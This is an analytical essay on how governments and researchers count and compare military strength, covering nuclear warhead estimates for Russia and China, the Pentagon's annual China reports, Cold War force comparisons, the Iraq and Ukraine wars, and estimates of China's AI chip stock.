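The end of the exchange has already made Russia's arsenal harder to estimate. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russian missiles carried about 1,596 warheads in January 2026, which under the treaty's rules would have exceeded the limit of 1,550 even before adding bombers. They do not accuse Russia of exceeding the limit, and they assume that its real deployments were close to the numbers it used to report. Their estimate could be too high, or Russia could have added warheads after it stopped reporting. Outsiders now have no recent Russian declaration to compare with the estimate, which would have helped settle the question.

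The remaining official figures on Russia's arsenal come mainly from the United States. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for long-range weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate 4,400, with almost the same number for long-range weapons. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about short-range weapons, which New START never covered. Most of their launchers can also fire conventional warheads, so counting launchers doesn't show how many nuclear warheads Russia has for them.

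American officials rarely publish the evidence behind their statements about other countries' arsenals, because it could reveal how they collected it. SIPRI warns that a military agency may also exaggerate a threat to get more money. When Russia supplied its own figures under New START and American inspectors could check them, outsiders had better evidence than one government's claims about another. They had no such figures for China, even before the treaty expired.

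Kristensen and Korda write the estimates for both SIPRI and FAS, so readers should be careful about treating the two as separate confirmations. The SIPRI tables summarise work that Kristensen and Korda publish with their FAS colleagues. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which reports build on each other's estimates without the reader noticing, as happened with estimates of China's military budget.

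Other governments are making the estimates harder too. In March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. China has not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, so researchers know less about how much material it could divert to military use.

The New START figures were credible because each government could compare the other's declarations with satellite images and count the warheads on a missile of its choice. The independent estimates became trusted because researchers listed their assumptions and came close to the totals the United States later announced. The estimates were least certain where researchers could see a silo or a launcher but had to rely on a rival government's claims about what was inside.

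## The Pentagon's annual report on China's military power

Many American claims about China's nuclear warheads come from a report the Pentagon sends to Congress every year. The Pentagon writes it unilaterally, without asking China for figures or visiting its bases. Chinese officials regularly denounce the report, but their government has never published most of the numbers needed to correct it.

### What Congress asked for

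In June 1997 the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) proposed a single report, in classified and unclassified versions, in which the Secretary of Defense would forecast China's military modernisation up to 2015. This led to the Department of Defense's *Future Military Capabilities and Strategy of the People's Republic of China* (1998). Congress then made the report annual in section 1202 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, which asked for the "current and probable future course" of China's military technology, along with its strategy, organisation and doctrine over the next 20 years.

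The first edition under this law, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), came out on 22 June 2000 and was 23 pages long. The Federal Depository Library Program's official archive, *Annual report on the military power of the People's Republic of China*, lists no edition for 2001, so the December 2025 edition was the 25th rather than the 26th.

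Congress had amended the requirement in 14 further acts by the end of 2022. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the report must now also cover subjects such as China's military attachés, its training of foreign officers and the army's part in mass detentions. The contents list of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023) goes up to page 188.

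That version of the law requires a report every year until 31 January 2027. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Finstad, 2025) proposed extending the requirement to 2030 and adding an analysis of how China would invade or blockade Taiwan.

### How the public version is made

The Secretary of Defense's office produces the report and consults other departments. Estep (2025), in *Make the Pentagon's China Report Really Matter*, describes extensive analytical work inside the Pentagon, some of which he saw as a member of its Indo-Pacific policy team. Aviation Defence Universe's *DoD releases 2019 report on military and security developments in China* (2019) described the report as the US government's authoritative assessment, coordinated with other agencies. This consultation allows better-informed officials to correct mistakes, but officials may also use it to change the wording for diplomatic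 reasons.

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2011* (2011) quotes the law as requiring the report "in both classified and unclassified form". Members of the relevant committees can therefore see material that other readers can't. The public version uses words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to indicate the confidence behind many judgements, but it seldom shows whether the evidence is a satellite image, an intercepted message or a Chinese newspaper.

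*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) was published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. A passage on China's coast guard ends with "according to the same report", but the preceding text mentions no such report. The phrase is presumably left over from a draft that cited its sources.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The Department of War writes that China had more than 359 reconnaissance satellites in January 2024 and, a few pages later, that it launched 67 during 2024, bringing the total to more than 500. But 359 plus 67 is only 426. The higher figure may include satellites with a different main purpose, since the department calls them "ISR-capable" (able to do intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). Without a counting rule, a reader can't tell whether China's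 fleet grew by about a fifth in a year or by much more.

### The 2025 edition

The latest edition came out on 23 December 2025. Its most widely reported judgement was that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. According to the department, Chinese forces could probably strike targets 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and the navy wants nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) highlighted the first official confirmation that China had deployed the DF-27, a conventionally armed missile with a range of up to 8,000 kilometres.

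The edition also covers China's weaknesses. Of the 42 officers who joined the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022, eight had been removed or were under investigation for corruption. The department admits it is difficult to tell how much this has slowed China's military plans.

The new edition is about 100 pages long, much shorter than its recent predecessors, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It concentrates on new developments and drops most of the background, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). The tone has also changed, with a preface that describes relations with China as the strongest in many years and promises more contact between the two armed forces.

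The report is already out of date when it is published. Estep points out that the 2024 edition, released in December 2024, covered 2023 and "early 2024". The Tribune noted that the 2025 edition left out the barges China had built for landing troops on difficult beaches, because they appeared after the period it covered.

### Six editions of warhead forecasts

The Pentagon first published a number for China's nuclear warheads in 2020, and it has published at least one forecast in every edition since.

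| Edition | Current stockpile | Forecast | Later Pentagon estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade | Over 400 in the 2022 edition |
| 2021 | None given | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 |
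| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 | – |

The 2020 forecast was far too low. By the Pentagon's own figures, China reached the level expected for 2030 in about two years. The Pentagon had written "at least double", so the forecast was not strictly wrong, but an official who planned for 400 warheads would have been badly prepared for 1,000.

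The 2021 edition acknowledged that China was expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than the Pentagon had projected a year earlier. By then, independent researchers had found the new silo fields. The Pentagon seems to have extrapolated its first forecast from programmes that analysts already knew about, and the forecast failed when China started a much larger one.

Part of the apparent growth may come from a starting figure that was too low. If China had 220 warheads at the start of 2020 and 620 at the end of 2024, it added 80 a year, compared with 60 a year if it started with SIPRI's higher estimate of 320. The Pentagon has never publicly explained the difference, and it repeated the low-200s figure in 2025.

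The latest edition reports slower production. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) contrasts this with the previous estimate of about 100 additional warheads a year since 2020. The Pentagon nevertheless kept its forecast of over 1,000 warheads by 2030. From 620 warheads, China would need to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the beginning of 2030, or 63 a year to reach it by the end. Either rate is slower than China's average since 2020 if the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was right, but faster if SIPRI's was.

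In spring 2026 the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had more than 600 warheads and would add about 400 within five years, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026). That would bring the total to around 1,000 in 2031, perhaps slightly later than the Pentagon report forecast, although the numbers are too rounded to be sure. The testimony only weakly confirms the forecast, because both come from the same department.

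In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. China still had far fewer in 2020, when the Pentagon published its first figure. The agency had assumed a build-up that did not happen. The Pentagon made the opposite error in 2020, when it missed a build-up that had just begun. Both errors came mainly from misjudging what China would decide to build, which satellites can't show until construction starts.

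### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

SIPRI warns about budgetary motives to exaggerate, and the Pentagon has such a motive. Estep notes that the report makes no recommendations about American spending, and thinks it shouldn't. He does want the Pentagon to release it with the budget request, so that Congress can check whether the money addresses the threats identified. This would probably make the report more useful to Congress, but would also give the Pentagon a stronger reason to make the threats look large.

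The White House often has the opposite incentive. Taiwan Communiqué's *China's military threat continues* (2000) reported that the first edition came out months late because President Clinton's staff did not want to disturb relations with China. *China's Military Power*, a 2008 post by the blogger quakerscolonel, found that the Pentagon under President Bush had pulled back from some of its earlier "alarming" conclusions. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'* made a similar observation about the 2025 edition, whose language matched President Trump's new strategy.

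Readers can easily read too much into changes in the report's wording. In 2010 the Pentagon dropped "Military Power" from the title after Congress put the new title into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010, yet officials told The Washington Times (2010) that the change reflected President Obama's conciliatory approach.

The numbers in the 2025 edition seem to have changed less than the language. The preface is friendly, but the report warns that China's build-up has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", and it keeps the 1,000-warhead forecast. A reader could still suspect that politics influenced the reported slowdown in warhead production, because the Pentagon reported it in a year when the president was trying to improve relations with China. The public text doesn't contain enough evidence to tell whether it did.

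Congress can compare the public version of the report with the classified one, and each new edition exposes mistakes in the old ones. These checks work best on figures that the Pentagon repeats every year, such as the warhead count. They work less well against a bias that Congress shares with the Pentagon. Many members of the armed services committees also want a larger defence budget, and outside critics don't necessarily ask for more caution. The Heritage Foundation (2010) complained that the 2010 edition contained plenty of alarming information about Taiwan but left readers to draw the strategic conclusions.

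The Pentagon could also reduce doubts by describing what it doesn't know. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2002) listed "gaps in knowledge" first among its topics. A range for the number of warheads, with reasons for both ends, would be more informative than "over 1,000".

### China's replies

When the Pentagon raised its warhead forecast in November 2021, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the report ignored the facts and was full of bias. He called the United States the world's biggest source of nuclear threats. Two months later Fu Cong, the ministry's head of arms control, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces. Neither man gave a warhead count, and Fu's denial was hard to reconcile with the satellite images of the silo fields.

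China's defence white papers are a more substantial response, although they don't address the American report point by point. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in 2000* (2000) appeared four months after the first annual American report, and has sections on military spending, troop cuts and nuclear weapons. Later papers disclosed some useful figures. The 2013 paper put the navy at 235,000 personnel and the air force at 398,000, and the 2019 paper divided military spending into personnel, training and equipment.

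The Chinese government may well think that keeping its warhead total secret protects its smaller arsenal from attack. But as long as the total is secret, a Chinese denial of the American figure can persuade only people who already trust Beijing, and there is no official alternative to that figure.

### Readers outside the United States

Estep writes that foreign governments regard the report as the most authoritative public evaluation of China's military. He is a former Pentagon official and so not a neutral source, but some examples support his claim. Japan's annual defence white paper cites the Pentagon's warhead estimates. The Taiwan Communiqué, a newsletter sympathetic to Taiwan, summarised the first edition within weeks, and the Indian newspaper The Tribune covered the latest one at length.

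Japan, Taiwan and India have good reasons to use the report. All three worry about China, and none can match the American network of satellites and other sensors. A government can also cite an American figure without revealing what its own spies have found. Their use of the report therefore shows that it is convenient and fills a gap, but doesn't independently confirm its figures. The Tribune's article relied heavily on Erickson, an American scholar who teaches at the US Naval War College, so it gave Indian readers a largely American view of the report.

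### *Soviet Military Power* and the Soviet reply

The China report has a Cold War predecessor in *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy booklet the Pentagon first published in September 1981, when President Reagan was seeking large increases in military spending. Congress had not required it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger chose to release a public version of a secret briefing for NATO defence ministers. By 1990 the Pentagon had produced nine editions under that title.

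The booklets gave the public many more figures on Soviet weapons than the Soviet government did. They showed Soviet bases and weapons in dramatic paintings because the Pentagon wanted to keep its satellite photographs secret. Readers could not tell which details an artist had copied from a photograph and which he had imagined. The American writer Tom Gervasi later published an edition with his own corrections in the margins, and called the original a propaganda document.

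The Soviet defence ministry answered in early 1982 with *Whence the Threat to Peace*, a booklet in a similar style about American forces. Like the later Chinese responses, it accused the United States of causing the arms race and disclosed little about the forces in dispute. In public claims about nuclear weapons in Europe, Soviet officials counted 975 medium-range missiles and aircraft on their side and 986 on NATO's, while Reagan claimed a Soviet advantage of about six to one. The two sides had made different choices about which aircraft and missiles to include and whether to count British and French weapons.

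Better evidence became available when the Soviet Union opened up, and some of it allows a direct comparison.

| Subject | Claim in *Soviet Military Power* | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | 441 launchers deployed (1987 edition) | The Soviet Union declared 405 deployed under the INF Treaty in late 1987 |
| Lasers at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan | Able to attack satellites | American visitors in 1989 found lasers far too weak to be weapons |

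The American count of SS-20 launchers was only 9 percent above the number the Soviet Union declared, which inspectors then checked. Part of the gap may have come from launchers that the Soviet Union was already withdrawing. The Pentagon was much less accurate about the lasers. It had correctly identified a site where Soviet scientists had tried to develop laser weapons, but it seems to have wrongly concluded that they had a working one.

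Judging how well missiles would work was also harder than counting them. In 1985 American intelligence lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, a long-range missile cited in warnings about a Soviet first strike. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had overstated the Soviet threat to American missile silos and submarines when it argued for new weapons.

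A rival's estimate can also be too low. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western estimates. Outsiders have been unable to verify his figure, but if it is roughly right, the United States had tracked the missiles fairly well by satellite but failed to count thousands of warheads in storage.

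Other governments used the Pentagon's figures on China because they had few alternatives and because the Pentagon's yearly estimates exposed some of its earlier mistakes. They also had reason to doubt the figures, since the Pentagon kept its evidence secret and had an interest in the result. China's denials did little to discredit the figures because China offered no warhead count of its own.

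## Counting weapons and judging military capability

The US Navy's battle force, the official count of its combat ships and the vessels that support them, was 291 ships in May 2026, according to Navy chief Admiral Caudle's statement to the Senate, *On the Posture of the United States Navy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025) cites a Pentagon figure of more than 370 ships for China's. Both totals are probably about right, but anyone who looked only at the number of ships would misjudge both navies, because the American fleet weighs more than twice as much as the Chinese one and can carry more than twice as many missiles in its launch tubes.

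Analysts sometimes compare forces by adding up their weapons and troops, which critics call bean counting. The alternative, net assessment, compares how two forces would perform against each other, taking into account their training, geography, doctrine and logistics. During the Cold War, analysts also tried to improve the counts by giving better weapons a higher score.

### Which navy is larger?

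CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* compared the Chinese and American fleets by several measures in June 2024. *Top Ten Navies by Aggregate Displacement, 1 January 2026*, on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, republished an amateur analyst's tonnage estimates, and the growth rates it gives imply the totals below. The number of American carriers comes from the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Navy Is Going To Shrink*.

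| Measure | China | United States | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle force ships | Over 370 | 291 | China |
| Warships over 1,000 tonnes with missiles or torpedoes | 234 | 219 | China |
| Destroyers | 42 | 73 | United States |
| Vertical launch cells (built-in tubes for large missiles) | About 4,200 | About 9,900 | United States |
| Nuclear submarines | 12 | 66 | United States |
| Aircraft carriers | 3 | 11 | United States |
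| Total tonnage | About 3.2 million | About 7.4 million | United States |

Even the number of ships depends on the counting rule. The Congressional Research Service gives three totals for China's navy in 2020. China had 360 ships by the rule the US Navy applies to its own fleet. The Pentagon's report listed 348, because it included small missile-armed patrol craft but left out support ships. Another Navy table left out both and listed 239. The United States had 296 battle force ships that year, so it was 64 behind, 52 behind or 57 ahead, depending on the total used. The first comparison is the fairest, since the American total includes support ships. Erickson (2023) notes that a written instruction requires the US Navy to count Chinese ships by the same criteria as its own.

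A government can also report a larger fleet by changing which vessels it counts. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy reveals large 450-ship fleet expansion in 2026 plan* reports that the US Navy expects to have 450 vessels by 2031. That total includes 68 auxiliaries and 83 uncrewed vessels, which leaves about 299 battle force ships, only eight more than in 2026. Because the plan lists the categories separately, a reader can subtract the auxiliaries and uncrewed vessels to recover the count under the old rule.

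Tonnage gives more weight to large ships, which can sail farther and carry more weapons. But aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships account for about 90 percent of the American lead in CSIS's comparison. If missiles make carriers too vulnerable to use against China, most of this lead would matter little in a naval battle. Tonnage can also rise while a fighting fleet shrinks. In the amateur tracker, the US Navy gained 124,303 tonnes in 2025, but about 86 percent of this was one support ship missing from the previous year's count. The navy commissioned no destroyers that year, while China commissioned seven.

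Missile cells are closer to what matters in a battle, but their number is a poor basis for forecasts. American ships had 222 times as many cells as Chinese ships in 2004 and less than three times as many in 2024. CSIS extended this trend and projected that China would overtake the United States by 2027. But the ratio fell quickly at first because China started with almost no cells, and to meet CSIS's date it would have to add thousands within three years. The Lowy Institute's *China's naval growth goes vertical* later estimated that China had about 4,432 cells and would have nearly 9,000 by 2035, still slightly fewer than the United States has now.

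The cells don't all hold the same weapons either. Breaking Defense cites an IISS assessment that China's new missile submarines will probably carry anti-ship missiles, while American ones typically carry land-attack missiles. China is preparing for a naval war in the Western Pacific, while the United States also needs its fleet to project power elsewhere. The American lead in total cells would therefore be smaller near Taiwan, at least at the start of a war.

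The Congressional Research Service calls both ship numbers and tonnage a "one-dimensional measure". It lists Chinese weaknesses that neither measure shows, including anti-submarine warfare, resupply at sea and a lack of recent combat experience, but it still considers the trends useful. China's battle force grew from 220 ships in 2010 to 360 in 2020 under the same counting rule, so a reader can be confident that the balance was shifting, even without knowing who would win a war.

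### From tanks to armoured division equivalents

The best-known counts of the Cold War came from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook that the IISS has published since 1959. It lists each country's troops and weapons by service and type. It has long carried a warning that it does not assess capability or cover training, morale or leadership. Politicians quoted its totals anyway, often to show the Warsaw Pact's large advantage in tanks.

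Many Soviet tanks were older than NATO's, so American analysts looked for a fairer measure than a simple count. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) traces one of the main attempts to an army analysis centre in the early 1970s. The centre rated each weapon's firepower, mobility and protection against a reference model of the same type. It then multiplied the rating by a weight for that type of weapon and added up the results for each unit. A division's strength in armoured division equivalents (ADEs) was its total divided by that of a standard American armoured division.

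The calculation below uses invented numbers and only three types of weapon. Each entry is the number of weapons multiplied by the rating and the weight.

| | American armoured division | Soviet-style division |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 × 1.0 × 60 = 18,000 | 325 × 0.8 × 60 = 15,600 |
| Artillery | 100 × 1.0 × 70 = 7,000 | 150 × 0.8 × 70 = 8,400 |
| Infantry carriers | 500 × 1.0 × 10 = 5,000 | 300 × 1.0 × 10 = 3,000 |
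| Total | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| Strength in ADEs | 1 | 0.9 |

The Soviet-style division has more tanks and guns but scores 10 percent lower. If the analyst had rated its tanks at 1.0 instead of 0.8, it would have scored 1.03, higher than the other division. Analysts had to base both the ratings and the weights partly on judgement, which is also the main weakness of SIPRI's TIV. The scores did not measure how accurately crews could shoot or whether fuel would arrive.

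Soviet officers also looked for a common unit. A paper in the files of the CIA (1976), apparently a translated Soviet military article, proposed using the division, because every army had divisions and there were only three basic types. Neither side's unit became a standard. In *Correlation of Forces*, the American major Hogg (1993) complained that his army still had no realistic standard method for comparing forces. The CFE negotiators had avoided needing a common unit by capping each of the five classes of treaty-limited equipment separately.

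### Could NATO have stopped a Soviet attack?

In the 1980s, American scholars used such scores to argue about whether NATO could stop an invasion of West Germany without nuclear weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2018) lists eight contributions from 1988 and 1989 alone. The participants knew roughly how many divisions each side had but disagreed about what those divisions could do.

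In an optimistic 1982 article, John Mearsheimer put the Pact's advantage at about 2.5 to 1 in tanks but only about 1.2 to 1 in armoured division equivalents (ADEs). He relied on an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. He argued that NATO could prevent the Pact from reaching that ratio if NATO mobilised soon after the Pact did.

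Barry Posen replaced the rule of thumb with a model of the fighting. It tracked how many divisions arrived each day, how quickly each side lost them and how much more front NATO would have to defend as the attackers advanced. He also increased NATO's score by half because ADE scores didn't include supply, repair and command, on which NATO spent more than the Pact. In the model, NATO's front collapsed under assumptions that favoured the Pact but held under those he found more plausible.

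Joshua Epstein shared some of this optimism but rejected the three-to-one rule, since attackers had won many battles with much lower ratios. In his own model, commanders adapted, so a defender who was losing too many troops could retreat to slow the losses. Eliot Cohen thought all three were too optimistic. He argued that NATO's democracies might hesitate to mobilise, that some of its armies were in poor condition, and that a Soviet attack would probably begin with surprise. He also doubted that public data were good enough for such precise models.

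A simplified example shows how much these assumptions mattered. Suppose that the Pact could bring 60 ADEs to the front and NATO could bring 40:

| Assumption about NATO | NATO's effective strength | Pact advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ADE scores taken at face value | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Half as much again for better support | 60 | None |
| A fifth of its forces arrive too late | 32 | 1.9 to 1 |

Analysts also had to translate the overall ratio into a ratio at the point of attack. If NATO spread its 40 ADEs evenly over eight sectors, it would have five in each. The Pact could match it in seven sectors with 35 ADEs and send the remaining 25 to the eighth, where it would outnumber NATO by five to one. Mearsheimer answered that so many divisions would not fit, because forests, hills and towns left only a few good routes into West Germany. Most of the attackers would have to wait behind the first wave.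 A pessimist could reply that these waiting divisions would be an advantage if NATO's defenders were exhausted by the time the second wave arrived.

More accurate tank counts could not have settled this dispute, because it also depended on whether Belgium would mobilise on time and how much NATO's repair workshops would help. The war that would have tested those assumptions never happened. Cohen was probably right that the models looked more precise than they were, but Posen's approach let readers see his assumptions and replace the ones they disagreed with.

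### Andrew Marshall's office

A small Pentagon staff, the Office of Net Assessment, had been making such comparisons with secret intelligence since 1973. Andrew Marshall ran it from then until 2015. A typical assessment followed both sides over many years in one area of competition, such as the European front or the war at sea. The staff looked for asymmetries, where one side was strong in something the other could not easily match, and for signs of how Soviet leaders judged the balance by their own criteria. Marshall wanted to diagnose problems and generally left recommendations to others.

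The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid outsiders to study things that don't appear in a weapons count. In 2003, for example, the Dupuy Institute studied Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine for Andrew Marshall, the office's director. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Orders Changes to Pentagon’s Office of Net Assessment* describes the office's assessments as highly classified, so outsiders have little basis for judging their accuracy.

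On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to close. His memo reassigned its staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had accused the office of "egregious waste, fraud and abuse", according to *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane*, an article hostile to the office in The Blaze, a conservative outlet.

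Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the Office of Net Assessment, defended it in an article posted by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. He credited the office, which had about a dozen employees and a research budget of roughly $20 million, with repeatedly changing American strategy and foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, warned that the closure would weaken American analysis of China and increase the risk of miscalculation.

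A Pentagon spokesman announced a plan to rebuild the Office of Net Assessment in line with the department's priorities, The Independent reported. Hegseth wanted a proposal within 30 days, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025). It is unclear what came of the plan. In June 2026, Net Assessment was under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in an official list by the Department of Defense (2026).

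### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, commentators often described its army as the fourth largest in the world. The army had several thousand tanks and had recently fought Iran for eight years. Epstein forecast that the United States would suffer roughly 3,000 to 16,000 casualties driving it out of Kuwait. Mearsheimer expected a quick victory with American losses below 1,000, and was among the few to come close. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and about 240 of nearly 800,000 coalition troops died in combat during the whole campaign.

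American commanders had estimated that more than 500,000 Iraqi soldiers were in and around Kuwait, but later studies suggested that many units had been far below strength and that the true number was perhaps 350,000 or less. An overcount of this size still can't explain such a lopsided result.

In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle questioned the popular explanation that the result came from superior technology, such as thermal sights that let American gunners see through smoke and sand. He pointed out that US Marines with much older tanks had also suffered very few losses. He then changed one condition at a time in a detailed computer simulation of a tank battle at a map line called 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply if the Americans had no thermal sights, but also if they kept their sights and the Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries.

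Biddle concluded that skill and technology had each increased the other's effect, because Iraqi mistakes that would have been survivable against older weapons were deadly against advanced ones. Other analysts give more credit to the six weeks of bombing before the ground attack. A single simulated battle can't show how much each factor mattered in the war as a whole. But all of these explanations involve factors that a count of tanks leaves out.

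### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022, *The Military Balance* listed about 900,000 active troops for Russia and fewer than 200,000 for Ukraine. Russia's army had more than three times as many tanks in service as Ukraine's, and the gap between their air forces was even wider. Many experts who looked beyond the numbers also expected a quick Russian victory. General Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces reached the outskirts of Kyiv but withdrew from northern Ukraine about five weeks after the invasion began.

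The national totals exaggerated Russia's advantage because most of its armed forces stayed at home. Even by the highest American estimate, the force around Ukraine numbered 190,000, about as many as Ukraine's active forces before Ukraine called up its reserves. An analyst who counted only the troops available for the invasion would have had good reason to doubt a quick Russian victory.

Better counting would not have been enough to predict the outcome. RUSI later estimated that Russia had outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1, four times the 3 to 1 advantage required by the old rule of thumb, but the attack still failed. Many Russian soldiers had learned only at the last moment that they were going to war, and their columns ran short of supplies on a few crowded roads.

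*The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), by Cohen and the historian Phillips O'Brien, reviews what prominent Western specialists published before the invasion. The specialists had paid close attention to Russia's new weapons, reforms and doctrine, but much less to corruption or whether its soldiers could carry out the doctrine. Few had studied Ukraine's armed forces, and many belonged to a small circle whose members relied on each other's work. Estimates of China's budget and nuclear arsenal have the same weakness when reports that seem to agree share a source.

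Two of the specialists, Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, offered a different explanation in June 2022. They argued that Russia had designed its units for a war with full mobilisation and then used them without one. Many units arrived with crews for their armoured vehicles but too few infantry to fight alongside them. If they were right, even an accurate count of vehicles would have overstated what the units could do. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor plan does more damage to an army that is also poorly trained and short of soldiers.

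Later fighting in Ukraine partly vindicated the analysts who relied on counts. In a war of attrition, Russia's stocks of old tanks and shells and its larger population mattered a great deal, and observers who had dismissed its army after it failed to take Kyiv were surprised by how well it recovered. Counts seem to be a better guide to how long a country can keep fighting than to how its first campaign will go.

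### Why rivals still exchange counts

Governments would find it very hard to exchange net assessments instead of counts, though that would be the obvious response to these failures. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could agree on what a tank was, and inspectors could count the tanks in a barracks. But the two sides could never have agreed that NATO's better logistics made its divisions 50 percent stronger, and no inspection would have settled the disagreement.

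An honest net assessment also has to describe the assessor's own weaknesses. To share one, NATO would have had to tell Moscow which of its national corps were unready and how many days they would need to reach the front. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that disclosure would harm NATO's security far more than a tank count would. Governments therefore keep their net assessments secret, which also prevents outsiders from criticizing the mistakes in them.

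Rivals can agree on how many weapons each side has without agreeing on what the numbers mean for military capability. Even an agreed count can do harm if officials treat it as a forecast, as many did in 1991 and 2022. Counts are less risky when governments use them to notice change. If a neighbour doubles its tanks in five years, that is an important change even if nobody knows how well the crews would fight.

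Governments believed counts of ships and tanks when a written rule set out what to count and outsiders could see the objects. They had more reason to doubt scores and net assessments, which depended on judgements that a rival could not check and could not be expected to share. The forecasts for Iraq and Ukraine failed mainly because people used accurate or nearly accurate counts to predict how well forces would perform.

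## The figures now published on national AI capability

Research institutes and a few government agencies, most of them American or British, publish nearly all of the figures used to compare national AI capability. They can't inspect foreign data centres, and they have no common rule for assigning chips to countries. But unlike the people who counted Soviet tanks, they can use the sales that listed companies must report to shareholders, and they can download some Chinese developers' best models.

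| Kind of figure | Who supplies it | What it counts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Research institutes | Computing capacity | Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but few can check the inputs |
| Test scores and indices | Test makers and institutes | Tasks solved, or users' votes | Anyone with access to both the model and the test |
| Government evaluations | American and British agencies | Performance of another country's models | Outsiders for public tests, nobody for secret ones |
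| Declarations required by law | AI companies and chip exporters | Training compute or chip sales | The regulator |

### How many AI chips does China have?

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Like SIPRI's TIV, the unit lets analysts add up different kinds of items. Anyone can recalculate a chip's value from the manufacturers' specifications.

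ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, used this unit in April 2026 to add up every chip that Chinese companies could have bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
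| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. About three-quarters of the imported chips were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so they make up less than half of the imported computing capacity. But the H20 has fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running a trained model. The H100e is a better measure of capacity for training models than for running them.

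For Chinese-made chips, Zakaria relied mostly on company reports. Huawei accounts for 77 percent of this row. The conversion uses the performance that manufacturers promise, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver it. If they delivered only 70 percent of it, the national total would fall by almost 10 percent.

Evidence of chip smuggling comes mainly from cases where someone is caught. For 2024, Zakaria took the think tank CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and counted each as equivalent to one H100 (H100e). For 2025, he ran a simulation that picked random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Its median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a single American criminal case involving executives of the server maker Supermicro.

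Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also found that the chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 were worth only about 103,000 H100e, because some were older models. Epoch estimated the total in two ways:

1. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said smugglers had diverted from legal buyers, almost 300,000 H100e. It then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of 530,000.
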